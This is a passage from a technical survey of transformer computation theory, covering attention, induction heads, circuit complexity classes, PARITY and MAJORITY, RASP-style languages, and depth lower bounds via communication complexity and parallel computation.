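# Open research directions in the theory of transformer computation and the mechanistic understanding of reasoning in language models

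## Transformers, reasoning steps and complexity classes

A transformer is a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and essentially all large language models now use it. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The text passes through the same number of processing layers whether the question is easy or hard, which limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out before it produces output. Models can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called chain of thought (CoT). Theorists study the resulting computation using computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, while interpretability researchers examine the internals of trained models to try to work out what they compute.

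### From text to the next token

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and maps each token to a vector, a list of d numbers. It then adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends on the token's place in the sequence. With neither this encoding nor the masking described below, attention would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words.

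The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For every position i it computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each by multiplying the position's vector by a learned matrix. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the block returns the weighted average of the values:

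s(i,j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d_key

α(i,j) = exp s(i,j) / Σₘ exp s(i,m)

output(i) = Σⱼ α(i,j) v(j)

Here d_key is the length of the key vectors. One such set of matrices makes up an attention head, and a layer usually runs several heads side by side. If all the scores are equal, a head returns the plain average over positions. If one score is far above the rest, the head returns very nearly the value at a single position. Some theorists replace softmax with hard attention, an idealisation in which a head reads exactly one position, because it makes proofs easier. (The replacement turns out to matter a good deal.)

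The feedforward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both blocks add their output to the incoming vector, so each position carries a running sum, called the residual stream, and later layers can use what earlier layers added.

Models that generate text also use causal masking, which sets the score between a position and any later position to minus infinity, so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position after the last layer. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats the number of layers as a constant but lets the input length n grow without bound, and most of the theory follows from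 this difference.

### Why a written token adds computation

After each forward pass, the model appends a token to the input and runs again on the longer sequence. If F(w) is the token the model produces on input w, and the dot joins strings end to end, then the first step of generation turns w into w·F(w), and the second turns that into w·F(w)·F(w·F(w)).

Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result computed in layer 20 at position 7 can reach layer 21 at position 7 or any later position, but it cannot reach layer 1 at any position. The longest chain of dependent steps therefore grows with the number of layers and not with n. The model can extend this chain by writing a token, which it chooses after the last layer and reads back at the first. The next pass can then start from a result that took the previous pass its full depth to compute. But one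 token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Later passes can also attend to the vectors at earlier positions, but a vector from layer 20 is still available only from layer 21 upwards.

Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* uses long addition to show why the number of steps should depend on the size of the problem. The schoolbook method needs twice as many intermediate additions for two 20-digit numbers as for two 10-digit ones. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle simulate any computer program, though how many steps it needs is a separate research question.

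### The induction head, a two-step lookup

A mechanism found in small language models shows how one layer can use the output of another. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A reasonable guess for the next word is "sat", because it followed "cat" earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers produce this guess.

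The head in the earlier layer, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at the first "sat" then encodes both "sat" and the preceding token, "cat". The head in the later layer is the induction head itself. At the second "cat", its query matches keys that record "cat" as the preceding token, so it attends to "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next word. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks this lookup into five computations: attending to the previous token, copying it, reading the query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream, matching, and copying to the output.

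The order of the layers matters because the second head searches for information that the first must already have supplied. Accordingly, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that the two parts formed together in a small trained model. The loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) fell at around step 200, just as first-layer heads became previous-token heads and second-layer heads became induction heads.

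Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour rather than their mechanism, because the weights of large models are hard to analyse directly. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that token more likely. They hypothesise that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text gets longer. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they switched off a head and measured the effect. They call the evidence for small attention-only models strong and causal, but the evidence for large models, where the hypothesis matters most, is mainly correlational. The mechanism also becomes more complex in larger models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*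 (2026).

### Three tasks and four complexity classes

Theorists compare a forward pass to a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates through which signals flow in one direction. Both perform many operations in parallel but few in sequence. The depth of a circuit, the longest path from an input to the output, roughly corresponds to the number of layers in a transformer. Because each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, theorists use families of circuits, one for each input length n, and study how the number of gates and the depth grow with n. In the three circuit classes below, the number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Most results also require uniformity, which means that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for every n. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) shows that without such a condition, a family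 can have the answers to an undecidable problem wired in.

Three tasks are enough to distinguish the classes. MAJORITY is the task of deciding whether more than half of the bits in a string are 1. PARITY is the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. The S5 word problem is the task of deciding whether, after n rearrangements of five objects in a row, every object ends up where it began. Each rearrangement is one of the 120 permutations that form the group S5.

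AC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where a gate may take any number of inputs. Such circuits can easily check whether all the bits are 1, or whether any of them is. But they can't count, and complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that neither PARITY nor MAJORITY is in AC0. Tracking the cups isn't in AC0 either, because a circuit that could track them could also compute PARITY. If we swap the first two cups for every 1 in a string and do nothing for every 0, the cups end up in their original order exactly when the number of 1s is even.

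TC0 keeps the depth constant and adds threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. A single threshold gate can compute MAJORITY. Two layers of gates can compute PARITY for strings of any length, using a construction from 1986 that Chiang and Cholak (2022) review in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. Let n be the length of the string and k the number of 1s. The first layer has n gates, and gate i switches on if k is at least i. The second layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. With three 1s the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0.

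NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. This is enough depth to track the cups, because a circuit doesn't have to update the arrangement one move at a time. It can combine moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it combines moves 3 and 4, then combine the results in the same way, so a thousand moves take ten rounds. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the S5 word problem is NC1-complete, which means that an AC0 circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a question about five cups. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track the cups, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1.

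P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in n, even if the steps must be done one after another. A typical hard problem in P is deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string.

| Class | What it allows | MAJORITY | PARITY | Five cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR, NOT | No | No | No |
| TC0 | Constant depth; threshold gates as well | Yes | Yes | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
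| NC1 | Logarithmic depth; at most two inputs per gate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P | Polynomial time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each class contains the one before it, but only the step from AC0 to TC0 is known to be strict, because MAJORITY is in TC0 and not in AC0. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even whether TC0 equals P is open. So a restricted transformer that stays inside AC0 certainly cannot compute PARITY, but a more realistic one that stays inside TC0 cannot track five cups only if TC0 and NC1 are different.

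### Four questions about one task

A statement such as "transformers can't do PARITY" could be about any of four things: whether any setting of the weights solves the task (expressivity), whether training finds such a setting (learnability), which method a trained model uses if it does solve the task, and whether anyone can establish that method by examining the model or its written reasoning. Chiang and Cholak distinguished what a network can recognise from what it can learn to recognise, with PARITY as one of their examples.

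Whether a transformer can compute PARITY, which asks if a bit string has an odd number of 1s, depends on how attention is idealised. With hard attention and no chain of thought, no constant-depth transformer computes it at all lengths. With softmax attention, Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer by hand that does. Its first attention head weights all positions equally to obtain k/n, the fraction of 1s. The feedforward block then marks position k by comparing this fraction with i/n at each position i. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether k is odd or even. The network made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, though its output probability approaches one half as the strings get longer.

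The construction requires every position to know the total length of the input, which most positions cannot know under causal masking. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes this requirement but uses two more layers. Although one layer is enough for MAJORITY, the paper also proves that it is never enough for PARITY.

The transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained did not learn PARITY, even with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their exact solution, which guaranteed that a correct setting of the weights existed. The many other configurations they tried also failed. When they varied the one weight responsible for computing k/n in a version of their solution, the error rose and fell so rapidly around the correct value that its local slope, which gradient descent follows to adjust weights, would give little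 guidance. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that small transformers fail to fit even their training data on PARITY, though the same kind of model succeeds on MAJORITY. They take the failure as a sign of an obstacle in optimisation, not a limit on expressivity. A theory in which hard attention makes PARITY impossible therefore predicts the failure correctly but for the wrong reason. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) points out that the more realistic expressivity bounds, for softmax attention, also leave the difficulty of PARITY unexplained.

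Written reasoning steps may change what a model can learn in training. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) studies a harder variant of parity, in which the learner must also discover which bits count. It proves that this variant is hard for models that learn from averaged gradients without supervision on intermediate steps and, as the title indicates, that transformers can solve it efficiently with chain of thought.

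Even if a model answered PARITY correctly on every string, we could not infer its method from its answers. It might count the 1s and check whether the count is odd, as both hand-built networks do, though the two networks work differently inside. Chiang and Cholak's network counts in its first layer, with a head that averages over all positions equally. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' network uses its first layer to split the input into several strings, and its second layer handles each string with a head that gives every 1 far more weight than a 0. A model with a chain of thought could instead avoid counting by writing down the running parity after each bit. For the input 1011 it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, where each new digit depends only on the previous digit and the next bit of the input.

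A single observation can narrow this down but rarely settles it. A map of the attention in the layer where the counting starts would distinguish the two hand-built networks. But computing MAJORITY also requires equal attention to every position, so the map alone would not show what the later layers do with the average. The written digits are similarly inconclusive, because a model could print 1, 1, 0, 1 and still get its final answer by some other route. One test is to change a digit in the middle of the chain, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes.

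## What one forward pass can express

Theorists usually study yes-or-no tasks and describe each one by the set of strings for which the answer is yes. They call this set a language. MAJORITY and PARITY, for example, are languages of bit strings. A transformer reads a string, turns the vector at the last position into a probability, and accepts the string if the probability is above one half. It recognises a language if, with a single setting of its weights, it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string, at every length n.

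A model does not recognise a language if it is right on all strings of up to a million bits but fails on some longer one. Its probability of accepting a string in the language can, however, be only 0.5001. Strobl and colleagues describe a stricter standard, under which the cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer) must stay below a fixed bound on every string. Which languages a transformer recognises also depends on how the theorist idealises attention and arithmetic.

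### Hard attention and the star-free languages

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves the result in its title for one version of hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position to the left of the current one, or the rightmost such position if several tie. The transformers have no positional encodings. A language is star-free if one can build it from single letters and the empty string using union, concatenation and complement, where the complement of a set contains every string outside it. The language (ab)*, which repeats ab any number of times, is star-free despite the star in its notation, because it can be defined as the strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and never contain aa or bb. The language (aa)*, the strings of a's with even length, is not star-free, and neither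 is PARITY.

The proof goes through Boolean RASP, a small programming language whose variables hold one true-or-false value per position. This program, in a slightly informal notation, checks whether a string contains two b's in a row:

prev(i) := b(j) at the nearest position j < i, or false if there is none

pair(i) := b(i) and prev(i)

found(i) := pair(i), or pair(j) for some j < i

On the string `abba`, the values of `found` are false, false, true, true, and the program accepts because the last value is true. In the transformer, each lookup to the left becomes an attention head, and the feedforward blocks compute the logic. Yang and colleagues also prove the converse, that every transformer of this kind translates back into a program, so the match between the two classes is exact.

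The result depends on the masking and the positional encodings. If a position may also attend to itself, as it can in ordinary language models, the transformer can no longer detect consecutive repeats of a letter. It must treat aba and abba alike, so no such transformer is equivalent to the program above. Sinusoidal positional encodings with rational values expand the class to all regular languages in AC0, which includes (aa)* but still not PARITY.

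Without masking, hard-attention transformers can recognize only languages in AC0, even with arbitrary positional encodings. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, showed directly that fixing a small share of the input, say 10%, can make the heads ignore almost everything else. The fixed symbols are chosen using the model's weights so that they get high attention scores. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with input length. Such a model therefore cannot compute PARITY, because every remaining bit still matters, or MAJORITY, because the remaining 90% of the bits can still change the answer. The argument does not rule out checking that a string contains only 1s, because a single 0 settles the answer and a head can look for it.

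The AC0 bound isn't tight. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that some languages in AC0 are beyond every hard-attention transformer.

### Why softmax attention stays inside TC0

With softmax attention and log precision (O(log n) bits per number for inputs of length n), a forward pass can count, but it can compute only functions in TC0. The proof builds a threshold circuit that simulates the transformer layer by layer.

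Each position's vector has a fixed number of values, so it takes c·log n bits for some constant c. A function of that many bits has only about n^c possible inputs, so a constant-depth circuit with polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates can store it as a lookup table. One table computes the score between two positions from their vectors, another the exponential of that score, and a third the whole feedforward block. The step in which attention combines all n positions needs a different method, because a table for it would need exponentially many rows.

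Hard attention selects position j if its score is at least as high as every other score, with some rule for ties. A single AND gate can check this after n comparisons, so hard attention needs nothing beyond AC0.

Softmax attention sums n terms in the numerator and n in the denominator. The circuit represents each term as a whole number no larger than n^c, so each total is at most n^(c+1). Negative terms are summed separately. For every possible total t, the circuit has one threshold gate that switches on if the sum is at least t. Each bit enters the gate through as many copies of its wire as the bit is worth, so a bit worth 8 has eight copies. The total is the largest t whose gate switches on, just as the gates gave the number of 1s in the two-layer circuit for PARITY. Each total again has O(log n) bits, so another lookup table can do the division.

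Each transformer layer therefore takes a fixed number of circuit layers. A transformer with L layers takes L times as many, so the circuit's depth does not depend on n, and the number of gates remains polynomial in n. One forward pass therefore cannot track five cups through n moves unless TC0 equals NC1.

But the proof doesn't show that transformers can do everything in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the bound essentially tight based on a construction in which the vectors get longer as n grows, which is a generous assumption. For vectors of fixed length, the question is open even for some simple arithmetic. Adding n numbers of log n bits each is in TC0, but Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues note in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report of a 2025 seminar, that nobody knows whether a fixed-depth transformer can do it.

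### Fixed precision takes counting away

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, whatever the length of the input. If a head attends equally to n positions, each weight is 1/n, which rounds to zero for large enough n. With a constant number of bits, softmax transformers are limited to AC0.

The same thing happens with floating-point sums. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tiny format that can represent 8 but rounds 9 down to 8. In this format, a running sum of 1s stops growing at 8, however many more 1s are added. The paper relies on a more general result that, if the machine adds numbers from smallest to largest, every format has some k such that copies of a number beyond the kth don't change the sum.

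As a result, these encoder-decoder transformers, which have no positional encodings, can tell whether a string has exactly five a's but not whether it has more a's than b's. With unlimited precision, they could make that comparison but could not detect exactly five a's, because an average gives only proportions, and five a's out of ten is the same proportion as fifty out of a hundred.

The class of languages that decoder-only models, the usual kind of language model, can recognize is also known exactly when they use floating-point numbers and no positional encodings. Ahvonen and colleagues credit Li and Cotterell with proving that these models recognize the same languages as finite automata that never return to a state after leaving it. Such an automaton can't check for two b's in a row, because it would have to return to an earlier state each time an a follows a single b. So the class is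 smaller than the star-free languages. However, models that round everywhere except inside attention can still count to some extent, so what a model can express depends on where it rounds as well as on the number of bits.

### C-RASP and the lower bound

An upper bound such as TC0 can rule tasks out, but it can't show that a transformer solves any particular task. For that, somebody has to supply the weights. C-RASP is a programming language that does this systematically. A program keeps true-or-false values and whole-number counts at each position, and it has only one way of moving information between positions:

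C(i) := #[j ≤ i : B(j)]

This counts the positions up to and including i at which B is true. A program can also compare counts and combine true-or-false values with logical operations. MAJORITY takes three lines:

ones(i) := #[j ≤ i : the symbol at j is 1]

zeros(i) := #[j ≤ i : the symbol at j is 0]

accept(i) := ones(i) > zeros(i)

For the input 10110, the running count of ones is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and the running count of zeros is 0, 1, 1, 1, 2. The last comparison is 3 > 2, so the program accepts.

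Altabaa and colleagues explain how the compiler turns a count into an attention head. It sets the query and key matrices to zero, which makes all scores equal, so the head returns the fraction of positions so far at which B is true. Two such fractions at position i have the same denominator, i, so comparing them is the same as comparing the counts. The compiler can turn any C-RASP program into a softmax transformer with causal masking, so a program that solves a task proves that some transformer solves it too.

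A transformer may still be able to do a task that has no C-RASP program, because real heads can attend based on content. C-RASP lies strictly inside TC0 and has no program for PARITY. Barcelo and colleagues add that it can't detect two b's in a row, which masked hard attention does with the three lines above. But masked hard attention can't compute MAJORITY. Each idealisation captures only part of what softmax attention does.

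### Why one symbol matters less in a longer input

At position n, the fractions that C-RASP compares may differ by as little as 1/n. Hahn's second argument, for softmax attention, shows that this shrinkage is hard to avoid. It has four premises:

1. The model uses softmax attention.
2. The positional encodings stay within fixed bounds as n grows.
3. The functions that act on one position at a time are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that they magnify a change in their input by at most a constant factor.
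4. The outputs for accepted and rejected strings differ by at least a fixed gap.

The second and third premises keep all the vectors within fixed bounds, and therefore all the attention scores, say between −B and B. Softmax can then give a single position at most e^B / (n·e^(−B)) of the weight, which is e^(2B) / n. If one symbol changes, every other position gives the changed position a weight of O(1/n) in the first layer, so the vectors at those other positions move by O(1/n). The vector at the changed position may move a lot, but the other positions again give it a weight of O(1/n) in the next layer. After a fixed number of layers, the vector at the end-of-string marker, which the model uses to produce its answer, has moved by O(1/n).

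With the fourth premise, this gives an impossibility result. Once n is large enough that the movement is smaller than the gap, changing one symbol cannot turn acceptance into rejection. Changing one symbol at a time can turn any string of length n into any other, so the model must give all strings of that length the same answer.

MAJORITY illustrates the effect. Suppose a head computes k/n, the fraction of 1s, and the output layer computes the score w·(k/n − 1/2), with w = 100, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−score). At n = 10, increasing the number of 1s from five to six raises the fraction from 0.5 to 0.6, the score from 0 to 10, and the probability from 0.5 to 0.99995. At n = 10,000, increasing it from 5,000 to 5,001 raises the fraction only to 0.5001, the score to 0.01, and the probability to 0.5025. The model still gives the right answer, but a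 small rounding error could reverse it.

The argument rules out MAJORITY as well as PARITY, even though transformers learn MAJORITY without trouble. It really describes a loss of confidence on close cases. PARITY has more of these because every string is one flip away from the opposite answer, whereas only strings near a tie are close for MAJORITY.

Barcelo and colleagues read many later constructions as ways around one of the premises. Each of the two networks that Chiang and Cholak built for PARITY drops a different premise. In the first, the gap shrinks. The second uses layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so (0.0001, −0.0001) becomes (1, −1). In practice, engineers add a small constant to the variance before dividing, which restores the third premise, but Chiang and Cholak set this constant to zero. Strobl and colleagues also list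 a 2021 construction by Yao and colleagues that handles correctly nested brackets of several types and includes n in the positional encoding.

| Construction | Task | Premise it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any star-free language | Softmax attention |
| Yao and colleagues | Nested brackets | Bounded positional encodings (and softmax in some heads) |
| Chiang and Cholak, second network | PARITY | Lipschitz continuity |
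| Chiang and Cholak, first network | PARITY | Fixed gap |

### May the weights change with the length?

A simpler fix in the MAJORITY example is to set w to 10n instead of 100, which would make the score after the deciding 1 equal 10 at every length. But the weights would then depend on n, and whether to allow this is the question of uniformity.

Barcelo and colleagues distinguish between changing the weights with the input length n and keeping them fixed while something about how the model runs changes with n, as precision does in log-precision transformers. A fully uniform transformer has one set of weights for all lengths. A weaker requirement allows different weights for each maximum length N, provided that a simple procedure computes them from N and that they give correct answers on all strings of up to N symbols.

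Whether the weights can depend on N matters for training, because if they do, one would have to train a new model for each maximum length. If no fully uniform transformer recognises a language, no trained model can generalise to all lengths on it. The TC0 bound survives in a nonuniform version even when the weights depend on length, as long as the weights also have O(log n) bits, because a circuit for length n can have the weights for that length built in.

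### The objection from finite context

Every deployed model has a maximum input length. A language restricted to inputs of at most that length is a finite set, which a large enough network could in principle store as a table. One could conclude that theorems about growing input length n have no bearing on real models.

Strobl and colleagues reply that the maximum context length keeps rising (they cite 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model) and that some predicted failures appear on short inputs. For example, trained transformers fail on PARITY at lengths between 2 and 50. A lookup table is impractical even at these lengths, since it would need about 10^15 rows for strings of 50 bits.

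The first part of this reply is sound, but PARITY is poor evidence for the second, because the failures at length 50 probably result from the optimisation obstacle described earlier, not from a limit on expressivity.

The constants hidden by O(1/n) are another difficulty. If attention scores range from −10 to 10, the bound on the weight of a single position is e^20 / n, which only drops below 1 when n exceeds 485 million. The bound therefore doesn't restrict the weight in a model with a context of 128,000 tokens. The TC0 bound is similarly loose at this length. Tracking five cups through 128,000 moves takes 17 rounds of pairwise combination, which a model with several dozen layers might be able to perform. Asymptotic theorems show that a fixed model must fail at certain tasks once the input is long enough, without giving the length at which it fails.

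### Open questions

Nobody has exactly characterized the class of problems that softmax transformers with log precision and fixed-length vectors can solve. The class contains C-RASP and lies inside TC0, and with enough padding tokens it becomes exactly TC0. An exact characterization would require a logic or programming language that compiles into these transformers and back, as Boolean RASP does for masked hard attention. Adding n numbers of log n bits each is a good test case. A proof that no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can do it would show that the class is strictly smaller than TC0, while a construction would rule out one of the obvious candidates for a problem that separates the two.

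Most limits on softmax transformers also depend on the unproved belief that TC0 and NC1 differ. One exception is the permanent of a matrix, a sum with one product for every way of matching rows to columns, which is provably outside uniform TC0. But the permanent is extremely hard for any computer, so this result reveals little about transformers in particular. An unconditional proof that one forward pass can't solve some easy problem, such as tracking five cups, would reveal more. Such a proof would separate TC0 from NC1 if transformers can solve every problem in TC0, but it might be possible without that separation if they can't. Unconditional limits exist for causally masked models with a fixed number of layers. For models without masking, Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that similar results would imply new lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit on which the standard proof technique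 fails.

A theory for bounded input length hardly exists yet. Participants at the 2025 seminar asked which languages a transformer can express up to some maximum length but not at all lengths, and which quantity should replace the input length n as the measure of difficulty when n can't grow. An answer would be a theorem with specific numbers, such as the smallest number of layers that suffices for five cups and 128,000 moves at a given vector length and precision. Researchers could then train models with slightly more and slightly fewer layers to see whether the predicted boundary appears.

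## How much depth a task requires

One forward pass with a fixed number of layers cannot track five cups through arbitrarily many moves unless TC0 equals NC1. If the number of layers may grow with the input length n, how fast it must grow depends on whether the task's steps can be regrouped or each step needs the result of the one before.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE and someone makes eight swaps of neighbouring cups. Following the swaps one at a time takes eight steps, but combining them in pairs, as NC1 circuits do, takes three rounds. Each entry below is a rearrangement, written as the order it would produce from ABCDE.

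| | Swaps 1 and 2 | Swaps 3 and 4 | Swaps 5 and 6 | Swaps 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions swapped | 1↔2, 2↔3 | 3↔4, 4↔5 | 1↔2, 2↔3 | 3↔4, 1↔2 |
| Round 1 | BCADE | ABDEC | BCADE | BADCE |
| Round 2 | BCDEA | | CBDAE | |
| Round 3 | DCEBA | | | |

The second entry in round 1, ABDEC, means "move the third cup to the end". Doing that to BCADE gives BCDEA, the first entry in round 2. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so n swaps take log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

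The method works because composing rearrangements is associative, which means the grouping doesn't affect the result. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out that the method works for any associative operation. If b layers can combine two items, on the order of b·log n layers can combine n of them.

Finite automata fit this pattern. An automaton reads one symbol at a time and changes its state by a fixed rule, so each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and these functions compose just as rearrangements do. Barcelo and colleagues list three ways to simulate an automaton with a transformer, all from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023). The simplest uses one layer per symbol, and the second uses about log n layers for n symbols. The third uses a constant number of layers and works if the automaton is "solvable".

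The hand-built networks for PARITY take a shortcut by counting the 1s instead of switching between two states at every 1. This kind of shortcut is available for rearrangements of up to four cups, but not for five, because rearrangements of five cups don't meet a condition from group theory called solvability.

### What logarithmic depth gains

Liu and colleagues' construction with log n layers needs different weights for each input length n and omits the residual stream. Merrill and Sabharwal remove both restrictions. They prove that for any regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise), a single set of weights works at every input length if the model runs the same block of eight layers log₂ n times, followed by nine more layers. Their model idealises attention by splitting it equally among the highest-scoring positions.

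A model that doesn't have to reuse its layers can track n moves with fewer layers, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5, where the brackets mean rounding up. Tracking 128,000 moves of five cups takes 17 rounds, or 73 layers. By the same formula, 32 layers are enough for six rounds, or 64 moves, and 80 layers are enough for 18 rounds, or about 262,000 moves. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it doesn't round the logarithm up.) The formula guarantees that suitable weights exist, but a cleverer construction might need fewer layers.

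Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one given vertex to another, can also be solved by doubling. A path of up to eight steps from i to j exists exactly when some vertex k lies within four steps of i and j lies within four steps of k. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer uses this to double the path length it can check every two layers, so 32 layers are enough for graphs with 128 vertices. But it needs one padding token for every triple of vertices, which is 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices. A graph with 2.1 billion vertices, the paper's figure for 80 layers, would need about 10^28 padding tokens, so padding would limit such a model before depth did.

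Extra width is a poor substitute for depth on these problems, because a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 if its width grows only polynomially in n. Even with logarithmic depth, a transformer cannot solve the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating a Boolean circuit given in the input, unless every problem in P has a highly parallel solution.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to track the product of a sequence of even permutations of five objects, which is as hard in theory as the full five-cup task. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, they recorded the greatest sequence length at which the best of several models was at least 95% accurate. Every 4.8 extra layers doubled this length, close to the 4 layers per doubling in the construction. Widening a six-layer model helped much less. On the fitted line, increasing the vector size from 128 to 1,024 raised the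 length from about 9 permutations to 30.

The fitted line and the construction agree only in slope, which doesn't show that the trained models pair neighbours. At 24 layers, the fitted line gives about 310 moves, while the construction guarantees 16. The construction may use more layers than short inputs need, or the trained models may use a method that is usually but not always right.

### Counting the bits that attention carries

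To prove that a task needs a certain depth, one must show that no setting of a shallower transformer's weights can solve it. Communication complexity provides a way to do this without assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. It measures how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function when each holds part of the input.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of N bits, and Bob has to decide whether the strings are equal after a single message from Alice. If she sends fewer than N bits, at least two of her 2^N possible strings produce the same message. When Bob's own string is one of these two, he gives the same answer whichever of them Alice holds, so he is wrong in one of the two cases. Alice therefore has to send at least N bits.

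Suppose a one-layer transformer reads Alice's string, then Bob's, then an end marker, where it gives its answer. Because of softmax, each head's output at the marker is one sum over positions divided by another. Alice can compute her part of both sums because the marker's query is always the same. She sends these partial sums to Bob, who adds his own, divides, and runs the rest of the model. With H heads, d numbers per value and p bits per number, her message has H(d + 1)p bits. If the transformer is always right, her message lets Bob solve the equality problem, so it must contain at least N bits.

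For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message is 66,048 bits long. Such a layer cannot compare two strings of 70,000 bits. A more powerful feedforward block would not help, because the argument already allows Bob to do any computation.

Similar arguments apply to more familiar tasks. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) gives a bound of this kind for the task in its title, which is consistent with Olsson and colleagues finding no induction heads in their one-layer models. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer must make some errors when composing two functions if their domain is larger than the number of parameters in the layer. For example, a text might list each person's employer and each employer's city, then ask in which city Ana works. The result does not show that the model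 fails on most such questions.

Without causal masking, the argument fails at the second layer because the vectors at Alice's positions also depend on Bob's string. To compute them, she needs Bob's share of the sums for each of her N positions, and sending those shares takes more bits than sending his whole string.

### k-hop induction and many machines

The k-hop induction task, as defined in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), chains together k of the lookups that an induction head performs. Each lookup, or hop, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it. The answer is the token reached after k hops. In the paper's example, `baebcabebdea`, the last token is an a at position 12. The most recent earlier a is at position 6, so the first hop leads to the b at position 7. The most recent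 b before that is at position 4, so the second hop leads to the c at position 5. There is no earlier c, so a third hop has no answer.

A transformer can follow k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, rather than about k, where the brackets mean rounding down. All positions find their first hops in parallel, so after two layers position 12 might hold a pointer to position 7, and position 7 a pointer to position 5. In the third layer, position 12 reads the pointer stored at position 7 and so gets its second hop, position 5. Each further layer doubles the number of hops, so six layers are enough for 16 hops, with a single attention head per layer. Small trained models show roughly the same threshold.

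To show that the depth can't be much lower, Sanford and colleagues use the Massively Parallel Computation (MPC) model, which computer scientists developed to study data processing on large clusters. The model spreads an input of n words (numbers of about log n bits) over many machines, each with memory for only about n^δ words, where δ is less than 1. In each round, a machine can compute any function of what is in its memory, but it can send and receive only as many words as fit in that memory. An algorithm's complexity is the number of rounds it takes.

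Sanford and colleagues prove a simulation in each direction:

- A transformer can simulate R rounds of MPC with R + 1 layers. Attention delivers the messages between machines. Because a head returns an average of everything it reads, each message is encoded with enough redundancy to recover it from the average. This takes vectors whose length grows with roughly the fourth power of the machines' memory, so the result is useful only if the memory is below about n^(1/4) words.
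- MPC can simulate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. It uses one machine for each token, one for each pair of tokens to compute their attention score, and others to move the results around, which comes to about n² machines.

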